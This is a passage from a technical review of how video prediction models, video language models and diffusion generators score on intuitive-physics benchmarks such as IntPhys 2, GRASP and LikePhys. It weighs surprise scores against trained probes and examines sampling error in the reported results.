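*IntPhys 2* classes Cosmos as a pixel-prediction model because its autoencoder learns codes from which it can rebuild the pixels. By that classification, a pixel-prediction model came within two points of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 uses the same basic training method as the original V-JEPA and a much larger training set, but it scored 11 points worse.

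Baldassarre and colleagues found a different order on IntPhys, with Cosmos-4B scoring 99.5% and the released versions of V-JEPA-L and V-JEPA-H scoring 92.2% and 89.4%. They scored Cosmos by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the codes that actually followed. Given the chance-level result for pixel error, Cosmos's accuracy on IntPhys ranges from about 50% to 99.5%, depending on how researchers calculate surprise. Cosmos scored only 44.8% on InfLevel. Baldassarre and colleagues regard all three benchmarks as a sanity check, not a way to rank models.

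V-JEPA-H scored 98% in one set of tests and 89% in the other. Garrido and colleagues had retrained it with a different way of encoding each patch's position, which may explain part of the gap. Because two versions of one model differed by nine points, it is hard to attribute V-JEPA 2's 11-point drop to any particular cause.

Li and colleagues at Apple came closer to a controlled comparison. They compared V-JEPA 2's training method with their own, SALT, using the same 3.6 million videos and the same total number of training steps. SALT trains an encoder to reconstruct pixels, freezes it, and then trains a second encoder and a predictor to predict the frozen encoder's representations.

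| Encoder being tested | V-JEPA 2 method, IntPhys | SALT, IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 76.6% | 72.4% |
| Medium, 300 million weights | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Largest, 600 million weights | 88.5% | 95.8% |

Neither method was consistently better, so a slowly updated target encoder does not appear necessary, and a target that has learned from pixels can work about as well. Baldassarre and colleagues' results also suggest that the encoder and predictor don't have to learn together, since DINO-world's encoder was frozen. The choice of encoder still mattered. With the same predictor, accuracy was 90.6% with DINOv2 and 80.7% with SigLIP2, an encoder trained to match images with text.

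Individual differences in the SALT table are weak evidence. Each score appears to come from a single model, and Garrido and colleagues' five runs of V-JEPA-L varied by 6 to 8 points on each property. Similar variation could explain why the medium encoder beat the largest one under the V-JEPA 2 method.

SALT also leaves the central claim untested, because both methods end by predicting representations. A test would need an IntPhys score for the first-stage model, which predicts pixels. Li and colleagues trained this model on the same videos with similar masking, but they report only its scores on other tasks, such as classifying actions.

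*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* makes the same general point about comparing V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE, since the released models differ in both architecture and training. To isolate the effect of predicting representations, a researcher would need to keep the following the same for both models:

- the training videos and the number of training steps
- the size and design of the encoder and predictor
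- the method of hiding patches
- the frame rate, window and context lengths used in the test
- the procedure for choosing a surprise score

The models would then differ only in their prediction target. The researcher would also need to train each model several times to tell a real difference from ordinary variation between runs.

Even that experiment would leave open whether pixel prediction fails to teach a model about objects or just makes its knowledge hard to detect. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) investigated this by training a separate probe on each layer, or processing stage, of the encoder to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. For V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy rose from near 50% to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the encoder. The largest VideoMAEv2 model showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not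 reliably do so.

A pixel-trained network can therefore contain information that separates possible from impossible videos, even when its prediction error reflects little of that information. But the probes learned from labelled IntPhys pairs, so they may have found a cue specific to this benchmark. Joseph and colleagues also found that the information was easiest to read in the middle of the encoder and harder towards the output. V-JEPA's usual surprise score relies on the output, so it may underestimate what the network represents.

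*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) further changes V-JEPA's training and aims to improve its dense features, which represent each small part of the picture. This could help in tests where one small object disappears and the rest of the scene stays the same.

*Time-JEPA* instead adds measurements of physical processes over time to the training. Its GRASP test used a single context length of two frames rather than the best one for each property. The original V-JEPA model averaged 50.7% across eight properties. Further training on video alone raised this to 55.6%, and Time-JEPA reached 57.8%, so most of the improvement came from the additional video. The starting score also shows how much a GRASP result can depend on the model version and test settings, since Garrido and colleagues' V-JEPA remained above chance with the same two-frame context.

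## Testing in realistic scenes with longer occlusions

V-JEPA's near-perfect scores on IntPhys come from plain scenes with a fixed camera, where a simple screen hides the objects. A group at Meta that includes some of V-JEPA's developers considered that test nearly solved and built a harder one, *IntPhys 2*. On its videos, the same kinds of model score only slightly above chance, while people make few mistakes.

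### What the new videos contain

*IntPhys 2* has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, made in Unreal Engine with realistic light, shadows and textures. They cover object permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, the principle that an object keeps its shape and other properties. Each scene has four matched videos. In one solidity scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either continues straight or changes course. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

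The designers thought the wall-like screens in the original IntPhys looked artificial. In the new fixed-camera scenes, a rotating cup, a rising hot-air balloon or a sheet of fabric covers the object. In the remaining scenes, the camera moves, for example by passing behind a wall and coming back. Objects also stay out of sight for longer than in IntPhys, GRASP or InfLevel. Because every scene involves an occlusion, there are no fully visible changes for comparison, which makes a failure harder to explain.

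| Split | Scenes | Videos | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 5 | 60 | 30 | Fixed camera, bright objects, three renderings of each video |
| Main | 253 | 1,012 | 506 | Fixed and moving cameras, in easy, medium and hard groups |
| Held-out | 86 | 344 | 172 | Moving camera, realistic objects, distracting detail |

The easy group shows brightly coloured spheres and cubes on a tiled floor. The hard group has objects such as suitcases in detailed surroundings, sometimes with leaves moving in front of the camera. Meta keeps the answers to the held-out set private, so researchers have to submit a model's judgements to Meta FAIR's public leaderboard, *Physical Reasoning from Video*, to get a score.

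Rendering the whole collection took about an hour, so the designers could have made far more videos. But they had to invent each kind of event by hand and didn't want many near-copies of the same scene. Because the collection is small, chance has a large effect on the scores.

### How people did

Three people rated each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), and the designers used the majority verdict. Each rater first watched ten videos of possible events and then judged at most 96 others in random order, so the 4,248 ratings required at least 45 people. The majority was right on 96.44% of the main set and 92.44% of the held-out set.

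A typical individual was probably less accurate than the majority. If raters make independent mistakes, people who are each right 89% of the time produce a majority that is right about 96% of the time. Raters also saw all four videos of a scene, so they could sometimes compare them from memory. Even so, the error on continuity was about 1% with a fixed camera and 6% with a moving one, while adults in the original IntPhys misjudged 47% of the occluded continuity videos. Since people can clearly do this task, a model's failure on it is more informative than a failure on those earlier videos.

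### Model scores and sampling error

The models had an easier task than the people because the designers scored the models on pairs of videos. When models had to classify single videos, their accuracy stayed around chance.

| | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| V-JEPA | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Humans, single videos | 96.44% | 92.44% |

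For a model that guesses on N independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is:

Standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / N)

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the 506 pairs of the main set and 3.8 points for the 172 held-out pairs. V-JEPA 2 therefore scores 3.4 standard errors above chance on the main set but only 1.7 above on the held-out set. The 95% confidence interval for its held-out score runs from about 49% to 64%, which just includes chance.

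The 57.5% accuracy on the main set looks stronger than it is because it is the best of about a dozen runs. The designers varied the length of the window, how far ahead V-JEPA 2 predicted, and other settings. A single run of guessing would reach 57.5% about once in 2,300 tries. If 12 independent runs were all guesses, the best would reach it about once in 200, so luck is still unlikely to explain the whole result. But picking the best run can easily inflate the score. If V-JEPA 2's true accuracy were 54% at every setting, the best of 12 independent runs would average 57.6%.

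The held-out score, which comes from a single run, doesn't have this problem. Together, the two results suggest that V-JEPA 2 has a small but real advantage over guessing.

Both standard errors also rely on the pairs being independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for GRASP. All 360 pairs for permanence, immutability and continuity come from just eight kinds of event, such as the rotating cup and the balloon.

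### Results by principle and camera

Splitting the main set by principle and camera leaves 52 to 94 pairs in each group. The last column shows the standard error for guessing, in percentage points.

| Principle and camera | Pairs | V-JEPA | V-JEPA 2 | Humans | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, fixed | 52 | 63.5% | 59.6% | 100.0% | 6.9 |
| Permanence, moving | 68 | 67.7% | 57.4% | 99.3% | 6.1 |
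| Continuity, fixed | 52 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 99.0% | 6.9 |
| Continuity, moving | 68 | 57.4% | 75.0% | 94.4% | 6.1 |
| Solidity, fixed | 52 | 50.0% | 46.2% | 96.2% | 6.9 |
| Solidity, moving | 94 | 52.1% | 58.5% | 95.2% | 5.2 |

Each model score is again the best of several runs, chosen separately for each group. With 52 pairs, the best of 12 runs of random guessing would average about 61%, so most of these scores are not clearly better than guessing. VideoMAEv2, which did little better than an untrained network on the original IntPhys, scored 65.4% on fixed-camera continuity, above both V-JEPA models.

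The exception is V-JEPA 2's 75% on continuity with a moving camera, which is four standard errors above chance, so sampling error alone is a poor explanation. But the 68 pairs in that test come from only five kinds of event, and the model scored 57.7% on continuity with a fixed camera, so it is too early to conclude that V-JEPA 2 has learned continuity.

The table leaves out immutability because the published figures for predictive models appear to contain a copying error. The "immutability" columns seem to show the totals across all four principles for each type of camera. V-JEPA 2's moving-camera score, for example, is given as 58.72%, which is impossible with 68 pairs but matches 175 of the 298 moving-camera pairs across all four principles. Its fixed-camera score, 55.77%, matches 116 of all 208 fixed-camera pairs. Together these make 291 correct pairs out of 506, which is exactly V-JEPA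 2's overall score.

### Training on what children see

Internet videos are full of cuts and close-ups, which makes them a strange way to learn about objects. Su and colleagues tested whether video from a child's point of view would work better. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore at home between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and compared the model with three others on the main set.

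| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Tutorial videos, 128 hours | 54% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need information about a child's own movements and actions. The results are compatible with this but don't strongly support it, because the models' scores span only four points, less than two standard errors. A test also can't show whether one kind of training is better than another when every model scores near chance. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials had scored over 70% on every property in the original IntPhys, so testing the SAYCam model on those easier videos would be more informative.

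The SAYCam model also had very little training. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* calculates from the released file that the model processed about 467,000 clips, or roughly 260 hours of video counting repeats, which is less than one full pass through the recordings. The large V-JEPA model processed about 600 times as many clips. More training may not be enough, though, since a later model trained for about 1,500 hours on similar footage scored only in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

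### Why V-JEPA 2 has two different scores

Su and colleagues report 52% for V-JEPA 2, which is 5.5 points (about 28 pairs) below the 57.51% reported in *IntPhys 2*. Both groups tested the version with the huge encoder on the same main set, so the difference must come mainly from how they ran the test.

Both papers reported the score from the best context length, but *IntPhys 2* also tried several window sizes and prediction lengths, which gave it more chances of a high score. Its best run used a window of 48 frames at 6 frames per second, or eight seconds. If Su and colleagues used the common 16-frame window, it would often have contained no frames of the object from before it disappeared. The growing context in *IntPhys 2* probably matters least, since it changed other models' scores by only about a point.

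A newer result is closer to the lower score. In *HERA*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026) obtained 52.57% with V-JEPA 2-G, a larger version of the model, using 48-frame windows. So a long window doesn't guarantee 57%, at least for that version. Running one released model under both protocols and publishing the score for every setting would be an easy way to settle the matter.

### Why scores fell

V-JEPA dropped from 98% on IntPhys to 54% on IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA 2 from 87% to 57.5%. The new videos differ from the old ones in several ways, any of which could have contributed to the drops.

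Camera motion is the easiest factor to assess. If the apparent totals above are right, V-JEPA 2 scored about 56% with a fixed camera and 59% with a moving one. The difference is well within sampling error, and if camera motion were hurting performance, the fixed-camera score should be higher. A moving camera may still make prediction harder, since the model has no information about where the camera will turn next, but keeping the camera still did not restore its earlier performance.

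Visual complexity alone doesn't explain the low scores either. On the easy group, which has plain shapes and simple surroundings, V-JEPA scored 52% and V-JEPA 2 scored 54%. The scores imply that this group has only 50 pairs, few enough that the results are consistent with a true accuracy of 65%, but not 87%.

Detail can still cause problems in individual scenes. When the designers turned Cosmos's codes for one simple scene back into pictures, the small ball was missing from some frames in which it had been clearly visible. A model that loses a visible ball in this way cannot be expected to track it behind a screen. Moving clouds and shadows could also hide a weak response to an impossible event. On the original IntPhys, such an event raised V-JEPA's average error by only about 1.4%.

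The designers favour memory as an explanation. V-JEPA did best with a window of less than three seconds, which they say is too short to judge most of the new videos. Even in a debug scene where the context was long enough to include the hidden ball, the model's error was no higher when the ball failed to reappear. They suggest that looking back almost 200 frames was too difficult. V-JEPA 2's eight-second window covers most of a ten-second video, so missing earlier frames cannot be the whole problem for that model.

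Yuan and colleagues tested the memory explanation by adding a small trainable memory to V-JEPA 2-G. The memory stores information from the early, middle and recent parts of the context and feeds it to the predictor, while the original model stays unchanged. Training the memory on 14,000 simulated videos from another dataset raised accuracy from 52.57% to 54.35%, a net gain of nine pairs out of 506. Five other memory designs gained one to five pairs.

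The reported gains were larger in certain groups, such as fixed-camera immutability, where accuracy rose from 46% to 63%. But the original model scored below 50% in all five groups listed, so some improvement would be likely by chance. The best context length was also chosen separately for each group. Better access to earlier frames may help, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it does.

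A model may also fail to use information it has. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, showed V-JEPA 2 simple animations of a moving ball and then hid the strip of the picture along the ball's path. They compared the model's prediction for the hidden area with its representations of the scene with the ball still there and without it. In 92% of 60 scenes, the prediction for the first two hidden frames was closer to the version with the ball. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of them.

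When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe could still decode what was inside from the encoder's representation for the full 3.5 seconds tested. The predictor made little use of this information. Yet the same model scored 84.2% on the original IntPhys in the same study.

V-JEPA 2 may therefore have judged many IntPhys videos correctly using something simpler than a lasting record of the object. A further training experiment by Xie and Alanwar also supports this possibility. They trained only the predictor, on simple artificial scenes, and the model's IntPhys score rose to about 94%. The score also rose, to 88.7%, when every object jumped to a random position in each training frame. Such videos can hardly teach a model that objects persist, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with computer-drawn scenes.

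But the cancellation argument shows that the simpler cue cannot be entirely local for IntPhys's occluded pairs. Xie and Alanwar found a faint trace of the hidden ball in the predictor's output. The models differed most when the researchers hid most of the surrounding picture, as in training, and the ball then remained detectable in one version's output for 1.1 seconds.

A weak trace of this kind might distinguish two nearly identical plain videos but not last through a longer occlusion in a busier scene. This seems the most plausible explanation at present, but it combines memory, visual complexity and a simple cue, and the existing scores cannot separate their effects. Trained probes also do worse on the new videos, scoring roughly 55–68% in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), which suggests that weak prediction is not the only problem.

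### An experiment to separate the causes

A researcher could start from the original IntPhys scenes, where V-JEPA succeeds, and change one feature at a time. The same objects and events would appear with a short or long occlusion, a fixed or moving camera, and plain or realistic surroundings, giving eight conditions. All eight would use the same frame rate and scoring rule, and the model's window would have to be long enough to cover the longest occlusion.

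| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Memory | Accuracy falls with longer occlusions, even in plain fixed-camera scenes |
| Camera motion | Accuracy falls when the camera moves, even if the occlusion is short |
| Visual complexity | Accuracy falls in realistic scenes with a fixed camera and a short occlusion |
| A simpler cue | Accuracy falls in the original plain scenes once the cue no longer gives the answer |

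Testing the last prediction requires an extra set of plain videos, with moving objects and legitimate exits, that models cannot solve by a simple before-and-after comparison. If two causes act together, as the weak-trace account implies, accuracy should fall by much more when both are present than the sum of their separate effects.

Each condition would need about 500 pairs. The standard error of a difference between two conditions would then be about 3.2 points, so a ten-point drop would stand out from noise. The researcher should also include a version of each scene in which the change happens in full view, because if a model fails there too, memory alone cannot be the cause.

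*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) further reduces the need for memory with a test that uses only two frames. It includes events such as the top object in a stack moving along with the one beneath it. If a model did well on such events but failed once objects had been out of sight for several seconds, that would be much clearer evidence of a memory problem than any current result.

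## Testing language models and video generators

V-JEPA and the other models discussed so far predict part of a video, so a researcher can compare the prediction with what appears. A language model that accepts video, such as Google's Gemini, replies in words, and its owner usually keeps private the numbers the model computes to produce them. A video generator turns a written description into a clip. It is trained to reduce its error in removing noise from a whole clip, not in predicting what happens next.

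Researchers have therefore had to change the test. They ask language models questions, and for video generators they either estimate the probability the model assigns to a video or train probes on its internal states. These scores don't measure quite the same thing as prediction error.

### Asking a language model

To answer a question about a video, a language model has to identify the objects, match them to the words in the question, judge the event and reply in a form the researcher can score. A failure at any of these steps looks the same as ignorance of physics.

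*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) splits its test into two levels. The first checks whether the model can recognise what is on the screen, such as a ball's colour or the direction it rolls in. The second has 16 tests from infant research, each with 128 videos of possible events and 128 of impossible ones. The prompt states that the video comes from a simulator and asks for a yes or no answer on whether a particular aspect of it is plausible. Naming that aspect, such as "the final position of the ball", gives the model a hint about where to look that infants don't get.

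None of the seven models, all from 2023, scored above 50% on the second level. People recruited online scored about 80% when three of them voted on each video. Some models scored well below 50% because Jassim and colleagues counted any reply that didn't begin with "yes" or "no" as wrong.

Results on the first level suggest that physics was not the main obstacle. The table shows how one model, Video-LLaMA 7B, performed on three of that level's tasks when the researchers changed only how they asked the questions.

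| Way of asking | Shape | Colour | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 49.1% | 49.6% | 48.7% |
| Yes/no question after an open question | 69.4% | 79.7% | 45.3% |
| Yes/no question after a worked example | 41.4% | 43.6% | 36.6% |
| Open question only | 87.2% | 93.2% | 14.1% |

Chance accuracy is 50% for the yes/no questions and the open question about shape, and 25% for the other two open questions. The model named a ball's colour correctly 93% of the time, but its answers to yes/no questions such as "Is the ball blue?" seemed no better than chance. The worked example lowered accuracy because models tended to repeat the answer it contained. The model could not identify the direction of motion with any of the prompts, and a model that cannot tell which way a ball is rolling is unlikely to notice that its path is impossible. Changing the prompts made no difference on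 the second level.

Jassim and colleagues also replaced the videos with written descriptions of the events. GPT-4 judged 75% of these correctly, so it could apply some knowledge of how such objects behave when it didn't have to process video. The Video-LLaMA models scored between 50% and 54% on the descriptions, so poor vision alone does not explain their errors on the videos.

Yes/no answers also lose information that a surprise score keeps. Several of the models said "yes" to almost everything on the first level, and a model that calls every video plausible scores exactly 50%. Suppose a less extreme model calls 10% of possible videos and 20% of impossible ones implausible. Its accuracy is only 55%, even though it calls impossible videos implausible twice as often as possible ones. If its answers are independent, it also gives both videos of a pair the same answer about three times in four,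 so the answers often don't show which video was more surprising to the model. A researcher can recover some of this information by reporting the two rates separately or, where the probabilities are available, by comparing the probability of the word "no" for each video.

### Scores from 2025 and what can change them

*IntPhys 2* put four language models through the same videos as V-JEPA. The models judged one video at a time.

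| Model | Easy group | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 53.8% | 53.2% | not reported |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 51.0% | 52.3% | 49.1% | not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7% | 52.3% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |

The first two columns give each model's best run, usually out of about a dozen. On the 1,012 videos in the main set, the best of 12 independent guessing runs would average about 52.6%, and Qwen-VL 2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better. Gemini 2.5 Flash was probably doing more than guessing, because its held-out score, from a single run on 344 videos, is about 2.3 standard errors above chance. The 64.4% on the easy group is less impressive than it looks, because with only about 100 videos, the best of 12 guessing runs would average 58%.

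These scores are not directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's 57.5% on the main set, because V-JEPA 2 had the easier task of comparing two videos. V-JEPA's 98% on the original IntPhys also came from comparing pairs. Its error on single videos for object permanence was 19%, so about 81% is a fairer figure to compare with Gemini's 56%.

The researchers tested a short, open prompt and one with detailed instructions that asked for either a digit or a yes/no answer. They ran every prompt at least twice because a model can change its answer to the same question about the same video even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The models, unlike the human raters, could not remember earlier videos, so the researchers gave them an advantage by reporting their best run. The scores therefore don't describe what a user would get from one ordinary question.

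A language model usually receives a sample of frames from a video, and the number that fits depends on the model. Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second video are more than a second apart. A ball might go behind a screen and come out again between two of them, and the input would not show that it was ever hidden. *IntPhys 2* tried several frame counts for this reason. A low score from a sparse sample may only mean that the model never received the evidence.

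Another check uses the debug set, which has three renderings of each of its 20 videos. The events are identical, but details that people easily miss, such as a cloud or a gust of wind, may differ. If the model labels one rendering possible and another impossible, the physics can't account for the difference. A model answering at random would give all three renderings the same answer a quarter of the time, and one that always answers "yes" would do so every time, so consistency means little without accuracy.

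These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so these scores don't establish a limit on language models at the end of 2026. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* lists newer submissions on the held-out videos.

### Estimating how probable a generator finds a video

Most current video generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a video and have the network estimate the noise. At noise level t, the network receives this mixture:

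x(t) = √a(t) × x + √(1 − a(t)) × ε

Here x is the video, ε is the noise, and a(t) falls from nearly 1, where the video is almost clean, to nearly 0, where it is almost all noise. *LikePhys* uses the error of the estimate, which it averages over noise levels:

L(x) = average of |ε − ε̂(x(t), t)|²

The network can separate the noise from the video only if it can predict fairly well what the clean video should look like. A low error therefore suggests that the video resembles what the model learned to generate. With suitable weights on the noise levels, the average error plus a constant is an upper bound on −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the video.

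*LikePhys* treats the video with the lower error as the more probable one, but this does not strictly follow from the bound. Suppose one video has a −log p of 100 and an upper bound of 101, and another has a −log p of 98 and an upper bound of 103. The second video is more probable, but its bound is higher. Using the same noise for both videos of a pair removes some random variation but does not guarantee that the two bounds are equally close to the true values.

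The measure also changes what counts as surprise. In principle, the improbability of a whole video is the sum of the surprises at each frame:

−log p(video) = Σ −log p(frame t | earlier frames)

If two videos share their opening frames, the terms for those frames cancel and the difference comes from the later frames. But a diffusion model doesn't calculate these terms separately. It receives a noisy version of the whole clip, including the frames after the impossible event, so it never has to predict the outcome from the earlier frames alone. The researcher learns how typical the whole clip is, but not when it became strange. The model also receives a text prompt that describes the ordinary event, such as "a pendulum swinging".

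The test has twelve simulated scenarios covering solid objects, cloth, liquids and shadows. Within each scenario, the possible and impossible videos have the same camera, lighting and objects, but the impossible one breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball may bounce higher than the point it fell from, or a block may jump partway down a slope. The main score is the percentage of pairs in which the impossible video's error is no higher than the possible one's. The table subtracts this score from 100% to give pairwise accuracy for five of the models. The last three columns come from the IntPhys development set.

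| Generator | Twelve scenarios | IntPhys permanence | IntPhys shape constancy | IntPhys continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 56.4% | 70.0% | 74.2% | 64.2% |
| Wan2.1, 14B | 56.2% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| LTX v0.9.5 | 55.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 50.2% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| AnimateDiff | 39.2% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Hunyuan scored highest of the twelve generators on the new scenarios, only slightly above Wan. Wan was at chance on IntPhys, while AnimateDiff came last on the new scenarios but third of nine on IntPhys. A generator's average on one set of videos is therefore a poor predictor of its average on the other.

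Hunyuan's IntPhys result is the most convincing. If a model ranked the four videos in each matched set at random, its average over the 90 sets would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. Hunyuan averaged 69.5%, nearly six standard errors above chance. No other generator scored more than two standard errors above chance. These videos include changes in plain view as well as hidden ones, so the result doesn't show that Hunyuan tracks objects behind a screen.

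The possible and impossible videos in the twelve scenarios are less closely matched than those in IntPhys, because the impossible ones contain frames that don't occur in the possible ones. This difference may have skewed the results for a flag waving in the wind, where eight of the twelve generators preferred the impossible video in more than three-quarters of pairs. In some of the impossible videos, part of the cloth freezes, and it may be easier to remove noise from still cloth than from rippling cloth. *LikePhys* offers a similar explanation for error rates above 50%, suggesting that impossible events can be visually easier to model.

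People rated the physical realism of videos generated by the models, to check whether the score is related to the quality of the models' output. The model rankings from these ratings and from the denoising error had a Kendall correlation of 0.44, which means they agreed on about 72% of pairs of models. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because there were so few models. Nobody outside the company can run the denoising test on a closed generator, since it requires the network's noise estimates.

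### Running a generator backwards

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* examines what a generator represents internally while it processes an existing video. Like Cosmos, the generators in these experiments work on compressed codes instead of pixels. To make a new clip, a generator starts from a code of pure noise and changes it in many small steps:

Next code = current code + step size × v(current code, time)

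The network calculates v, the direction and speed of the change. To run the process backwards, the researchers compress an existing video into a code and subtract the changes step by step until they reach noise. An exact reversal would need v at the earlier code, which they don't yet have, so they use v at the later code. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

The researchers record the activity in every layer of the network at each of 100 steps and average it over the clip. They then train a linear probe on 60 per cent of the data to tell possible videos from impossible ones, and test it on the rest. The probe classifies each video by a weighted sum of these averages.

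The probes classified 81.27% of single videos correctly for the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, averaged over the categories of IntPhys and InfLevel. The same kind of probe scored at chance on the compressed code. The researchers conclude that the generator itself constructs the physical information while removing noise.

The ten-point lead is partly due to averaging, because both figures are means over all layers. Joseph and colleagues found that probes on V-JEPA 2 stay near chance for roughly the first third of its encoder. A model whose information becomes readable only in later layers will have a low mean even if its best layer is very good. On IntPhys 2, all the models fell to between 55% and 68%, and the generators scored about the same as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE.

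Using 20 steps instead of 100 also lowered WAN's probe accuracy from 82% to 57%, although the recovered noise still produced a good copy of the original video. The researchers take this to mean that the information depends on following the generator's own path closely. A test with too few steps could therefore make a generator look as if it had learned nothing.

The conclusion that the input lacks the information is harder to defend. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, points out that the network calculates its layers from the compressed code and the text prompt, so the layers can make information about plausibility easier to read but cannot add any. Ghorbani confirmed that linear probes on WAN's code for IntPhys videos were close to chance, with 50–54% of pairs correct. But a probe got 78% of pairs right when it received the absolute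 size of the change from one moment to the next in each cell of a four-by-four grid.

The cancellation argument for matched sets helps explain the difference. A linear probe adds up weighted values, so if each part of the code depends only on neighbouring frames, the possible videos in an occluded set have the same total as the impossible ones, whatever the weights. The probe then can't place both possible videos on one side of a threshold and both impossible ones on the other. If the absolute size of a change is used instead, the totals no longer have to match, and subtracting two stored pictures has a similar effect. The chance result for the compressed code is therefore largely expected from the design of IntPhys, and it doesn't show that the information is missing.

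### How much depends on the probe

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared a linear probe with two other ways to read a representation. One is a small neural network that, like the linear probe, works on an average over the clip. The other is an attentive probe, which receives the separate pieces of the video and learns how to combine them over time. The researchers trained all three on 151 scenes from IntPhys 2, chose settings on 51 more and tested on the last 51.

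A scene counts as correct only if both possible videos get a higher plausibility score than both impossible ones. A random ranking would pass one scene in six, or about 17%, because there are six equally likely ways to split four videos into a top two and a bottom two. The table gives each model's result at its best depth, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Linear probe | Small network | Attentive probe |
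|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 39.9% | 58.8% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% |
| LTX-Video, a generator | 49.7% | 45.1% | 48.4% |

VideoMAE ranks last with the linear probe and first with the attentive one, while LTX-Video drops from second to last. Two papers that each used only one of these probes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about generators. With 51 test scenes, each scene changes a score by about two percentage points, and a score near 60% has a standard error of about seven points, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

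The attentive probe also classified 73–83% of single videos correctly for the V-JEPA and VideoMAE models, whereas *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found 55–68% with linear probes. Part of the apparent difficulty of IntPhys 2 for probes therefore comes from the choice of probe, not from what the models represent.

A more powerful probe could learn the task by itself, so Punzo and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the labels within each training scene. The attentive probe then passed only 8–20% of test scenes, close to the 17% expected by chance. They also shuffled the frames in the test videos. V-JEPA 2's score dropped from 78% to 55% in the run they used for this check, but V-JEPA 2.1's stayed at 61%.

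A violation of object permanence can be detectable even when a video's frames are shuffled. If an object is present in some views of its usual place and missing from others, and nothing carried it away, the video is impossible whichever view came first. Because physical events happen in an order, an unchanged score after shuffling looks suspicious, but it shows only that the probe didn't rely on that order. The cue it used could be sensible or accidental.

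### Why a probe and a surprise score can disagree

A probe learns from examples labelled as possible or impossible. If a researcher labelled every video with a red object "impossible", a probe could learn that too, but this would not show that the model expects objects not to be red. Shuffling the labels would not expose the mistake, because the link between colour and label would be a real pattern in the data. Probe accuracy shows that a representation contains information that separates the two groups, but not whether the model uses that information to form an expectation.

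A surprise score depends on the model's own prediction, so researchers need labels only when they count the correct answers. This is closer to the infant test, where nobody tells the baby which events are impossible.

V-JEPA did much better with a trained probe than when judged by its prediction error. Punzo and colleagues trained an attentive probe on Minimal Video Pairs, which pairs similar videos that have opposite answers. About 97% of the pairs they used came from InfLevel and GRASP. The probe classified both videos correctly in 95% of test pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Earlier tests that ranked the videos by V-JEPA's prediction error had put only 62% of pairs in the right order on InfLevel and 66% on GRASP. However, the probe had nearly 3,000 training pairs from the same sources, and AI2 had warned against this kind of help when it released InfLevel.

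Part of the gap may come from knowledge that V-JEPA's predictor doesn't use, as Xie and Alanwar found with V-JEPA 2 and the ball in the closed box. Another part may come from visual differences between the videos that are unrelated to physics. Probe accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

A surprise score can also succeed where a linear probe fails on the same information. Suppose one number records whether a model predicts a ball in the next frame and another records whether the ball is there, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The event is surprising when the two numbers differ. Prediction error, the absolute difference between them, is 1 for surprising events and 0 for the rest. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the two numbers, and no weighted sum can separate the surprising pairs (1-0 and 0-1) from the unsurprising ones (1-1 and 0-0).

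For this reason, the rankings from the two methods need not agree. On IntPhys 2, three models have results from both:

| Model | Surprise, pairwise accuracy | Linear probe, whole scenes | Attentive probe, whole scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 38.6% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 53.8% | 51.0% | 58.8% |

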